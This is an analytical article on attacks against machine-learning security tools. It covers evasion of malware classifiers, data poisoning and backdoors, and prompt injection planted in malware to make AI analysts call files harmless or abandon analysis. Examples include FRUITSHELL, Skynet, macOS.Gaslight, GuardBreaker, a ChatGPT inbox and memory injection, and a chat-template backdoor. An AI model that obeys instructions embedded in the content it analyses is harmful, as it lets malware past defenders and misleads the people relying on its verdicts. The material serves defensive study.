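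Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw as low severity because it affected only a spam engine and exposed an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring separately for each recipient. This is good reason to doubt that a copy of the filter would stay accurate for long or predict the final verdict, but a copy could still be useful because an attacker may need only a rough idea of what the filter tends to let through.

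The scores could reach outsiders when a customer's mail server returned an undeliverable message with the headers still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for non-existent recipients earlier. It also let them leave the scores out of the headers, which it said would not affect the product's core functions. The scores gave an attacker useful feedback, but administrators mainly used the header as a convenient way to see them in systems that received the mail after Proofpoint's filter.

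Running the model in the cloud helps with a different problem, offline testing by attackers. According to Microsoft, malware authors traditionally test new versions offline against antivirus products until one gets through. If the model runs only on Microsoft's servers, they have to test where Microsoft can watch them, or release the malware untested.

### Newer detectors and harder files

The Cylance model is now seven years out of date. Today's detectors train on more recent malware and do very well on ordinary test files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, along with a classifier trained on the earlier files. The classifier caught 94.48 per cent of malware in later files at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

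They also assembled 6,315 malicious files that were initially missed by every product on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The researchers recorded each file's first scan, checked again at least 30 days later, and selected files that no product had flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged later.

The new classifier also did poorly on these files. On a standard measure that combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.572 on the harder one. Some of the fall occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test files but only about 2 per cent of the harder set. Rarity can't explain most of it, though, because the classifier scored 0.899 on another test in which malware from families absent from its training data made up less than 1 per cent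 of the files.

The 6,315 files are evidence that good average results can hide a group of threats that many tools miss. They aren't evidence of deliberate attacks on classifiers, because a file may have escaped detection by being new. The method also can't find malware that every product still missed at the second scan, since the researchers labelled such files harmless.

Tests with deliberately altered files give mixed results. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five automatic disguising programs on tens of thousands of Windows malware files. In one collection, a widely used research classifier from 2018 detected 18,750 of the original files but missed at least one disguised version of 98.4 per cent of them.

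That classifier is an easy target, though. It caught only 42 per cent of the malware in the collection before anyone altered a file. The EMBER2024 classifier caught 97.6 per cent of the same originals, and the disguising programs had a fairly low success rate against it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček selected also resisted well. The antivirus results come from VirusTotal, where products may run without the cloud analysis that customers get. Nobody checked that the altered files still worked, so some of those that evaded detection may be broken.

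*PhantomCall* (2026) did include such a check. Its attack evaded three research classifiers in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, and 86 to 97 per cent of the files that evaded detection still behaved like the original malware. The attacker could see the classifier's score after each attempt, as Skylight could. Retraining the classifiers on altered files cut the success rate to between 26 and 83 per cent. Simple rules based on signs of the alteration flagged every altered file, but also 9.5 to 17.4 per cent of harmless files, far too many for a company that scans thousands of programs a day.

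Buyers may never see this weakness in a vendor's accuracy figures. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which compares Windows malware detectors, criticises earlier evaluations for measuring accuracy on a single test set, which hides evasion and concept drift.

### Classifiers that cannot count harmless features

One defence is to stop harmless features from lowering the score. A classifier built this way is monotonic, meaning that added content can never reduce the score. In the invented example, the designer would delete the row worth −45, and the malware would score 80 with or without the added text.

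Monotonic models for malware detection predate the Cylance case. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) applied them to records of what a program does while it runs, so that malware could not hide among harmless actions. Researchers at Berkeley proposed them for malware files in the same year, and Microsoft added its first monotonic model to Defender in late 2018. Microsoft later cited the Cylance attack, which used text from a game, as one that such models help to stop. It also mentioned LockerGoga, ransomware signed with a trusted certificate, which may make an ordinary classifier less likely to flag a file.

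Ignoring harmless features makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose a legitimate remote-support program reads other programs' memory and contains compressed code. It also has a publisher's signature and plenty of ordinary text, so the original classifier gives it 65 − 45 = 20 points and lets it run. The monotonic version gives it 65 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 70 would fix this false alarm but also let through any malware that scores 65.

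The Berkeley researchers accepted a drop of about 13 per cent in the detection rate in exchange for security. Herzog and colleagues measured this trade-off more fully on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Their strongest attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. This attacker evaded ordinary detectors about 96 per cent of the time on average and never evaded a monotonic one. But the monotonic detectors lost between 18 and 65 per cent of their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

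The team's detector, MalSets, reduced this loss of performance by keeping only the strongest piece of evidence on each of its internal measures instead of adding all the evidence together. When no one attacked, its F1 score was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic rule. When an attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps fed into the detectors' monthly retraining, the unrestricted version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 against a more persistent attacker, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. Most companies presumably face a level of attack between these two extremes, and they rarely know what that level is.

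The guarantee also depends on which features the classifier uses. The invented classifier adds 15 points when a file has no signature, so an attacker can remove those points by adding a signature. Gimenez and colleagues note that any feature based on proportions has the same problem, since adding text reduces the share of everything else. With a standard feature set that included proportions, their monotonic model resisted 73.5 per cent of attacks, slightly fewer than the ordinary model's 75 per cent. With 40 features chosen because attackers could not easily reduce them, the monotonic model resisted every attack. But the ordinary model resisted 99 per cent with the same features and was far better at telling malware from harmless programs. It scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the monotonic model.

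Careful choice of features therefore looks like the better use of effort, at least for Windows files, with monotonic models as a supplement. Microsoft's monotonic models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both and combines the results. In 2019, one monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. Even a perfect monotonic model only protects against added content, so an attacker who removes or rewrites the malicious parts can still lower the score.

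### Whether one fooled model matters

BlackBerry Cylance argued that the classifier was only part of its protection. The product also guarded memory and controlled scripts and external devices, and the company sold separate software for detecting suspicious behaviour. A disguised file still has to do something harmful, and other checks may catch it when it does.

Good evidence supports this argument. Košťál and Jureček describe an earlier disguising program that evaded the 2018 research classifier 54 per cent of the time but commercial antivirus products only about 2 per cent. Learning to evade one model evidently doesn't help an attacker much against a different product. Success rates against single research classifiers, including those in *PhantomCall*, therefore don't measure the chance of infecting a protected company.

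But the argument depends on the attacker testing against the classifier alone. Skylight ran its altered hacking tools on machines protected by Cylance, and the product did not stop them. Another program for disguising malware, reviewed by Košťál and Jureček, evaded two commercial products 93 and 99 per cent of the time when its developers targeted those products directly.

*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) tested AI agents that worked out how to evade whole endpoint security products. In 90 runs per product, the agents succeeded 20 per cent of the time against Elastic Security and 87.8 per cent against Windows Defender, which combines many detection engines. A month later, after the vendors had had time to learn from the files, the rates were 18.9 and 76.7 per cent. The results show that several layers can fail together when an attacker can practise against all of them. Because the agents had to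 get past every check, the results give little evidence of how often a classifier was the weak point.

Bypassing one model is therefore unlikely to defeat a layered product by itself, though it removes one obstacle. The bypass can also go unnoticed for longer in a layered product. If behaviour monitoring stops the malware that the file classifier now misses, infections do not increase, and the customer may not find out that the classifier has got worse until an attack gets past the behaviour monitoring too.

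## Corrupting what a tool learns from: Gmail reports and shared malware feeds

Poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas Skylight Cyber changed the malware and left Cylance's model alone. An attacker can poison a model without breaking into anything, because the makers of spam filters and antivirus products collect much of their training material from outsiders.

### From a stranger's upload to everyone's update

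The details differ between products, but the feedback loop usually runs like this:

1. Users, customers and partner firms send material to the vendor. A Gmail user clicks "not spam", a laptop sends back a suspicious file, and security companies share samples, often through VirusTotal.
2. The vendor labels each item as malicious or harmless. A spam report arrives with a label attached. For files, vendors often rely on how many antivirus products already flag them.
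3. The vendor trains a new model on the labelled items. Some systems also write new signatures, which are fixed patterns for recognising a known threat.
4. The new version goes out to every customer.
5. Its verdicts become material for the next round, both at this vendor and at others that copy them.

Vendors depend on outsiders for training data because they need so much of it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because companies write their own programs and run many versions of popular ones.

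An attacker can attack the first step by submitting false reports, specially made files or fake telemetry. At the labelling step, an attacker who can fool the products that supply the labels can choose the label.

The attacker's gain depends on what the model learns. Spammers want to hide threats, so they teach it that their kind of message is harmless. A vandal or a business rival might want false alarms instead, and teach it that ordinary software is malicious. A backdoor hides threats more selectively. The model learns to treat anything carrying a chosen mark, called the trigger, as harmless, and otherwise works as before.

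In one survey, a quarter of security managers said their organisations had suffered data poisoning, but few cases have details that anyone can check, and most of those are old.

### Spammers who vote

Gmail users can tell Google that its filter has wrongly marked a message as spam. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly abuse this feature by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google, where Bursztein worked, saw at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

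This is first-hand evidence that spammers try to poison the filter. Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the attempts let more spam through, so it is weak evidence that the filter got worse. Google noticed at least these four attempts and had reason to look for them.

Reports can also hurt innocent people. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app-store rankings. The same method would work against a legitimate company's newsletter if an email service blocked every sender that received enough spam reports. Bursztein therefore advises against letting reports trigger a penalty by themselves.

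### Ransomware that would not run

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020). In one case it lists, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same build time. The researchers found that somebody had put one piece of ransomware through a program that automatically rewrites code. Most of the resulting files wouldn't run, yet several vendors began to classify them as that ransomware.

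Only the uploads and the vendors' labels are documented. MITRE also states that the files poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family, but it gives no before-and-after measurements of any model, names no culprit and cites no published report. The purpose of the uploads is also unclear. Large numbers of broken files could train a model to look for traces of the rewriting program instead of the ransomware, but a hobbyist testing which products would detect the program's output would have left the same evidence.

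### Broken printers and an accusation

There is much better evidence for an attack on Microsoft. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software started flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. The false alarms reached hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct them. That autumn, two Microsoft employees, Jia and Batchelder (2013), explained in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that somebody had "poisoned" the company's automated systems with hundreds of crafted files the day before the false alarms began.

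The files were harmless programs with small pieces of antivirus signatures inserted, which caused other companies' products to flag them. Microsoft's system classified the files as disguised malware and generated a signature from their harmless code, so the signature also matched the real printer software. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, count about 300 of these files, none of which had been found in the wild. A partner company that copied a Microsoft signature also raised a false alarm.

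From late April, about 2,000 more files arrived, this time made of junk, and one nearly caused another false alarm. Two crafted files reached the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A vendor that correctly ignored those files could have lost marks for it.

The part of Microsoft's system that failed generated signatures and may not have been a trained model, but the attack followed the same route as an attack that poisons a model. A public upload led to a copied label, which then went out in a worldwide update. Microsoft never said who carried out the attack.

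Two years later, Reuters reported an accusation of such attacks in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). Two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company, said it had secretly tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he felt were copying his software.

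Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", but acknowledged a public experiment in 2010 in which it uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal to show that other vendors copied verdicts without examining the files. The company says it uploaded 20 files, while Reuters says ten. According to Reuters, Kaspersky told VirusTotal that it regarded the files as malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had declared all of them dangerous. Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and described them as clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

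Both sides agree that vendors copied each other and that outsiders could exploit this copying, but the secret campaign is only an allegation. Reuters later published extracts from emails, attributed to Eugene Kaspersky and dated 2009, that expressed a wish to hit AVG with false alarms and called an earlier action against a Chinese competitor a success. Kaspersky's company said the emails might not be genuine. The emails don't confirm that anyone attacked AVG.

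AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of doctored samples a year for four years, the last in early 2013. The timing matches the dates the former employees gave, but it would be just as consistent with another culprit. An Avast executive suspected malware writers having fun, and Kaspersky Lab says somebody did the same thing to its products in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files. If the emails are authentic, they make the accusation fairly credible, but no outsider has established that they are.

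### The same trick in 2025

By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because vendors were less ready to accept each other's verdicts. A newer experiment suggests that the weakness persisted. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) inserted a small, recognisably malicious file into harmless Android apps, where it didn't affect how the apps ran. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Antivirus products flagged all 160, with an average of 13 out of 62 products flagging each app. The researchers also submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No product flagged any of those, so the inserted file was responsible for the detections.

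They then simulated the effect of training a classifier on such labels, using about 32,000 apps and five combinations of model and features. When 328 of the apps (1 per cent) were harmless but labelled malicious, recall fell by 2 percentage points or less at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the worst-affected model's recall fell from 54.9 to 43.3 per cent, but its results varied a lot between runs. The paper calls this denial of service, which seems too strong for most of these results.

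Targeting a single app took far less poisoned data. The researchers simulated adding five altered copies of TikTok with false labels, which made up 0.015 per cent of the training set. With the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, four of the five models then always flagged the genuine TikTok as malware, and the other did so 80 per cent of the time. Recall on everything else barely changed. At the stricter setting, two of the models never flagged the genuine app after training on five copies.

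A real vendor would probably have other protection for an app as popular as TikTok. Altering an app breaks the publisher's digital signature, so a vendor can keep a list of trusted signatures and let the genuine version through. A small developer's app is at greater risk if it isn't on any vendor's list.

### A backdoor in a malware classifier

Researchers have built backdoors, though none of these incidents involved one. Severi and colleagues trained an ordinary malware classifier on a public collection of 600,000 Windows files, half malicious and half harmless. They poisoned the training data with 6,000 harmless files, equal to 1 per cent of the collection, that all had the same chosen values for eight of the classifier's 2,351 features. The files were correctly labelled, so checking the labels would have revealed nothing wrong, but the classifier learned to treat this combination of values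 as a sign of harmless software.

The researchers then gave the same values to malware that the unpoisoned classifier had caught. On average, the poisoned one caught less than 3 per cent of it. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 per cent.

That version assumed the attacker could set any feature to any value. In a real program, many features depend on one another or are almost impossible to set deliberately, and the team's editing tool could reliably change only 17. When the attack used only those features, with the same amount of poisoned data, the classifier still caught about 56 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger. Some of the edited malware also stopped working. This attack is much weaker, but getting 44 per cent of their known malware past a product would still be very useful to a criminal.

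The attacker must also know which features the classifier uses and get enough files into the training data. If a vendor trains on tens of millions of files, poisoning 1 per cent of them would take at least 100,000 crafted programs. Uploading that many unnoticed would be hard, but a successful attacker would have a trigger that works for many kinds of malware and against every customer.

### Language models that nobody retrained

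Attackers can manipulate tools built on language models without poisoning their training data. MITRE records a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Radware, a security company, sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for ordinary help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions. The researchers also showed that such instructions could plant entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which affected later conversations.

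The catalogue also includes an attack on models that people download and run themselves. These models come with a template, which is code that arranges the text the model receives. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered the template so that it added an attacker's instructions when a trigger appeared in the conversation. This backdoor worked on eighteen models from seven families.

Neither experiment tested a security product, and the results apply to such products only in part. An AI analyst that stores lessons from past cases has a memory similar to ChatGPT's, but Microsoft's triage agent stores only approved corrections, so an attacker would also have to mislead a person. The altered template matters to a SOC that downloads a model from a public collection, but customers of a hosted service don't handle that file. In both cases, who can write to the tool's memory and where the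 model came from matter more than the amount of poisoned data.

### Protecting the loop

The simplest defence against mass reporting is to limit how much any one source can contribute. Suppose 100,000 honest users each report one wrongly filtered message, while a spammer with 500 accounts makes 1,000 false reports from each:

| Rule | Honest reports count as | Spammer's reports count as | Spammer's share |
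|---|---|---|---|
| Every report counts fully | 100,000 | 500,000 | 83% |
| Only five reports per account count | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| An account's second report counts ½, its third ⅓, and so on | 100,000 | about 3,740 | 3.6% |

Bursztein recommends both kinds of limit. The spammer could respond by buying more accounts on the busy black market. But under the five-report rule, the spammer would need 100,000 accounts to regain the original 500,000 counted reports.

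Weighting reports by reputation makes the attack even harder. The vendor gives more weight to accounts whose earlier reports proved correct and very little to new ones. This also discounts reports from honest new users, and it does not stop an attacker who steals an account with a good record.

For files, the vendor needs to know where each sample came from and who decided on its label. The 300 files that fooled Microsoft had never appeared in the wild, which was a warning sign, but that can't be the only test because brand-new malware has no history either. After the attack, Microsoft started requiring companies that shared samples to attest to their source, and it changed its automation to stop giving "credit" for other vendors' detections, as Batchelder and Jia explain. The second change is probably more valuable, because if 13 companies copy a fourteenth, their 14 matching detections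 reflect only one company's judgment. Keeping records of each sample's source also lets a vendor remove everything a bad source contributed and retrain.

Automatic cleaning of the training data is less dependable. Lan and colleagues tried a method that removes any sample whose label disagrees with those of the most similar samples. The altered copies of TikTok resembled one another and shared the same false label, so comparing them did not expose it. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the method gave almost no protection. It also removed so much good data that, even without an attack, one model's recall fell from 66.8 per cent to as low as 14.3 per cent at the stricter setting.

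Severi and colleagues got better results with software that looks for unusual groups of files. It found all 6,000 poisoned files from their most effective realistic attack on the ordinary classifier and restored detection to 99 per cent, but it also discarded about 11,500 harmless files. When the researchers chose a trigger that blended in with normal software, it found only 204 poisoned files. That trigger was also much less effective, and the poisoned classifier still caught 83 per cent of the malware carrying it. The software worked only after the defenders narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

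A vendor can also keep a trusted test set of known attacks and known harmless items, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, and require every new model to classify them correctly before release. The labels have to come from people or sources outside the feedback loop. Otherwise, the same poisoned data can get into both the model and the test, as nearly happened when the crafted files reached AV-Test. Someone also has to update the set by hand, which is slow and expensive.

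Such a test should catch a broad shift like the one Gmail's spammers wanted. It will catch a targeted false alarm only if the targeted program is in the test set, so the set should include the software that customers need most, including printer drivers. The test is nearly useless against a good backdoor, because the model gives the right answer for every item that doesn't carry the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

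## Malware with text written for the AI analyst

Since January 2025, some malware authors have put text in their files for language models to read. The computer never runs this text, just as it never ran the game text that fooled Cylance's classifier. The game text only shifted the classifier's score, but the newer text works only if a model acts on its content, which makes it a form of prompt injection.

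Some malware writers include text meant to make the AI analyst call the file harmless, while others try to make it give up before it reaches a verdict. At least one of these files comes from a real attack on a target in Ukraine, and another belongs to malware linked to North Korea. Evidence that such text has fooled a commercial product is much harder to find.

### Why a model may obey the file it is judging

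Before a language model can judge a file, other software has to extract the text. This software can take everything from a script, including comments, which are notes for programmers that the computer skips. With a compiled program, it extracts any readable text and often roughly reconstructs the code. It then puts this material into a prompt with the tool maker's standing instructions and a question, such as whether the file is malicious.

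The model receives the instructions, the question and the file as one continuous text. Tool makers can put markers around the file's contents and tell the model not to obey anything between them. But the markers are also text, and although the model has learned to respect them, no mechanism forces it to. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) calls this an architectural weakness of today's language models, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

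A malicious script might begin with a note saying that the company's security team has already approved it. A human analyst would question who wrote the note. A good model may also take authorship into account, but nothing in its input reliably identifies who wrote each sentence. It has to infer this from the wording and position of the text, and the attacker controls the wording and has some control over the position.

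Text written for an AI analyst may cause worse harm than a wrong verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model operates a reverse-engineering tool and sometimes has permission to run commands on the analyst's computer. A model that obeyed instructions in a hostile file could do serious damage in such a setup, though the malware authors discussed here did not attempt this.

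### Asking for a harmless verdict

FRUITSHELL is the oldest known example. It is a short script for PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, and it gives an attacker remote control of the computer that runs it. The author named the variables after fruit to disguise what the code does. In two lines at the top, the author tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, according to *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security research group Cisco Talos.

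Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL. They vary a lot in complexity, and some belong to an advanced collection that Fetterman calls ROZESHELL.

The actors who copied the comment evidently thought that an AI analyst might read their work, but they may have had no idea whether the comment would help. There is a copy of FRUITSHELL on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and adding two lines to a script takes almost no effort. The copies are therefore no evidence that the comment ever fooled a product.

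The other early example is a program its author called Skynet. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal in early June 2025. It looks half-finished, since it sets up resources it never uses and prints the data it collects to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. In the code, the author tells the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has found no malware.

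Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their original task. The company also ran the file through its own AI-based analysis system. *AI Evasion* reports that the system correctly identified the file as malicious and flagged the attempted prompt injection in it.

Skynet's failure is only weak reassurance. The passage was clumsy, and a better-written one might have worked. The researchers tried it on very few systems, and both named models are now well over a year old. Check Point Research also couldn't tell whether the malware's author was serious.

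Fetterman calls FRUITSHELL the first file of its kind, while Check Point calls Skynet the first documented case. Both can be right. The FRUITSHELL script dates from January 2025, about five months before Skynet reached VirusTotal, but the report on Skynet came out first, published by Check Point Research on 25 June 2025. Google's report on FRUITSHELL came out around the start of November, when TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) listed FRUITSHELL among five newly discovered families. There may well be older files that nobody has noticed.

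Cloudflare runs customers' code on its network and uses automated systems, including language models, to check that code for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers were investigating a surge of scripts for tunnelling internet traffic when they found one with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, aimed at the company's AI reviewers. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) doesn't report that the company's models accepted the script. The discovery prompted a large experiment, which provides some of the best evidence on whether such notices work.

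### Making the analysis stop

An attacker who can't get a false verdict from the model may try to stop it from giving any verdict. The simplest way is to put text in the malware that makes the model respond as if something had gone wrong.

macOS.Gaslight, which attacks Apple computers, takes this approach. It can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and it lets its operator run commands on the machine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The link rests on Apple's malware rules, which place the file in a family that the researchers already associated with the country.

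The file contains 38 invented system messages. Some report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated operation failures, and others are false warnings about security flaws. The messages imitate the markers that a triage tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file's contents, so a model could mistake them for reports about its own session. It might then abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Disk-full errors occur in an agent's ordinary work and it has good reason to take them seriously, whereas a direct order to ignore malware looks suspicious.

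SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on a language model. It reports that the file was uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026 and that a month later the site's static engines, which examine files without running them, still didn't detect it. This failure isn't evidence of whether the fake messages work, because they were written to make a language model abandon its session, which conventional engines don't have.

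GuardBreaker is ESET's name for a trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that installs further malware. The group put an unrelated request for help with building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments. Makers of language models train them to refuse such requests, and the group apparently hoped that a refusal would stop an AI scanner before it reached the malicious code.

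In its September 2026 account, ESET explains the comment's purpose but does not name any product that stopped analysing the malware because of it. ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This is plausible, since the group has also checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of what the group knew about this particular target.

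A refusal may also be harder to prevent than a false verdict. A false verdict requires the model to treat the file's text as an instruction, whereas a refusal may only require the model, or a separate safety filter in front of it, to detect a forbidden subject. A model could therefore correctly attribute the request to the file and still decline to discuss it. Teaching models to separate evidence from instructions is worthwhile, but it may not prevent these refusals.

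Attackers had used the trick before September. In June 2026, attackers in a campaign called Hades planted malicious packages in PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The security company Socket found that they had placed invented system instructions and text meant to trigger a refusal ahead of the malicious code. StepSecurity, another security company, found a prompt in the same broader campaign that instructed any model to ignore the code and report the package as clean.

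News coverage went further than this evidence. Ferreira (2026) states in the headline of *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that scanners skip the malicious code. ESET, which summarises the findings of both companies, describes only the text in the packages and what it was meant to do. The same caution applies to Shai-Hulud, another piece of malware. Its leaked code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing it, but SentinelLABS does not report whether the string worked.

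Another attacker tried to hide the malicious code. Socket's researchers found a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. Its main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the repeated phrase fills the window, the malicious script may never reach the model.

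A phrase of 25 characters repeated 50,000 times comes to about 1.25 megabytes. The models in Cloudflare's experiment could accept between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes, so this much padding would overflow some of them but not others. ESET describes the package as an attempt and does not identify any scanner that missed it. A scanner could defeat this version fairly easily by removing repeated text before passing the file to the model.

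### How often the text works

Cloudflare first tested models on code excerpts of about 1,500 words, with notices addressed to AI at the top. For most of the cheaper models, adding more of these notices made detection more likely. The researchers suspected that the test was unrealistic, because attackers sometimes scatter comments through a file and a working scanner reads more than the first page.

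They then took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and inserted from one to more than 1,000 comments at random places. Seven models, some fast and cheap and others flagship, judged the results in a total of 18,400 requests. The table gives the share of scripts they called malicious.

| Comparison | Without added comments | With added comments |
|---|---|---|
| One cheaper model, 20 comments | 90% | 67% |
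| One flagship model, 1,000 comments | 67% | 76% |
| Average, comments under 1% of the file | 67.3% | 53.3% |
| Average, comments over 25% of the file | 67.3% | 99% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments are most likely to nudge a model towards classifying code as harmless, because a huge number of them looks like fraud. The fall of 23 percentage points in the first row is large enough to be good evidence that some models are vulnerable.

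The last two rows are less convincing, because file size could explain much of the difference. Twenty comments of 100 characters each make up 4 per cent of a 50-kilobyte script, but less than 0.1 per cent of a 3-megabyte one. The group with few comments for its size will therefore contain disproportionately many large files. The models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes, with or without added comments. The group in which comments make up more than a quarter of each file would contain mostly small files, which the models were good at anyway. In one of Cloudflare's comparisons between files of similar size, a moderate number of comments raised detection by 4.9 points.

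The result for large files is probably the most worrying in the study, because an attacker doesn't need a clever passage if hiding a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate code library works better. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, which may have removed the malicious part and caused some of the misses. But models with larger context windows also missed malicious code that was in their input. Unlike the repeated phrase in the npm package, the library is real code, so a scanner can't delete it as padding.

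Cisco Talos examined text that malware authors had written themselves. Fetterman covers 84 distinct samples from the FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The techniques range from simple comments to "template spraying", which targets particular language models. The name suggests that malware authors include the formatting that several models use to separate parts of a conversation, hoping that one version will match.

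The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. The Cisco Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (2026) gives this as the rate for the techniques in general, but the group's study reports it only for the best ones, so a typical technique presumably succeeded less often.

On that figure, a tool that let a language model decide alone would do what the attacker wanted with about one in three files that used the best techniques. That is a poor result for a defence, especially as the passage takes the attacker almost no effort to write. The defender can improve the odds by running the analysis more than once. If three runs were independent, and the tool held any file that at least one of them flagged, the attacker would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. The runs wouldn't be independent, though, because a passage that misleads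 a model once is more likely to mislead it again, so a second opinion from a different model would be better than another run of the same one.

The 35 per cent is not a rate of successful infection because, as with the Cylance bypass, a steered analysis is only one failed check in a chain of tools. Models also missed about a third of the malicious scripts in Cloudflare's experiment before anyone added a comment. The harm from the text is the increase in what a model misses, which varies widely between models.

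Some malware authors clearly don't rely on text written for the AI analyst. According to Cisco Talos, MANTLEMAZE also abuses flawed drivers, the software that connects Windows to hardware, to disable endpoint detection from the core of the operating system. An intruder who can do that may consider the text a minor addition.

It is also unclear how many of these files reach victims. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. Most of the rest were prototypes, security tests and files submitted by researchers. The proportion may differ for malware with text written for AI analysts, because the collection covers much more than that, including malware that merely borrows an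 AI company's name. Still, the number of samples on VirusTotal is a poor measure of how often a SOC will encounter the technique.

### Can defenders always find the text?

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this technique, because a model can only be influenced by text it can read, so the malware's author has to leave that text plain. Malware authors normally scramble anything revealing. Skynet's author encrypted most of the text in the program, but encrypting the message to the AI would have defeated its purpose. Cisco Talos advises security teams to treat a program as suspicious if it contains commands addressed to analysis systems.

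The argument holds at the point just before input reaches the model. The text must be readable by then, so a simple scanner placed there can read it too. This makes the defender's task easier than with poisoning, where they may have to find a few thousand odd files among millions.

The text isn't always readable in the original file. Scripts and programs often contain encoded parts, and a capable AI analyst will decode them. macOS.Gaslight, for example, carries an encoded Python script for stealing data. Its fake messages were elsewhere, but a malware author could put one inside such a script. A scan of the original file would then miss the message, and the model would read it after decoding. To catch it, the scanner would have to check every new piece of text the analysis produces, including the output of the model's tools.

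Recognising the purpose of the text is harder still. A search for commands addressed to AI would probably catch FRUITSHELL and Skynet. It could easily miss GuardBreaker, whose comment contains a question about a weapon and needn't mention malware analysis. The messages in macOS.Gaslight look like computer errors, and the npm package repeats a phrase. Defenders can write a rule for each of these once they have seen it, but the next malware author can use different text.

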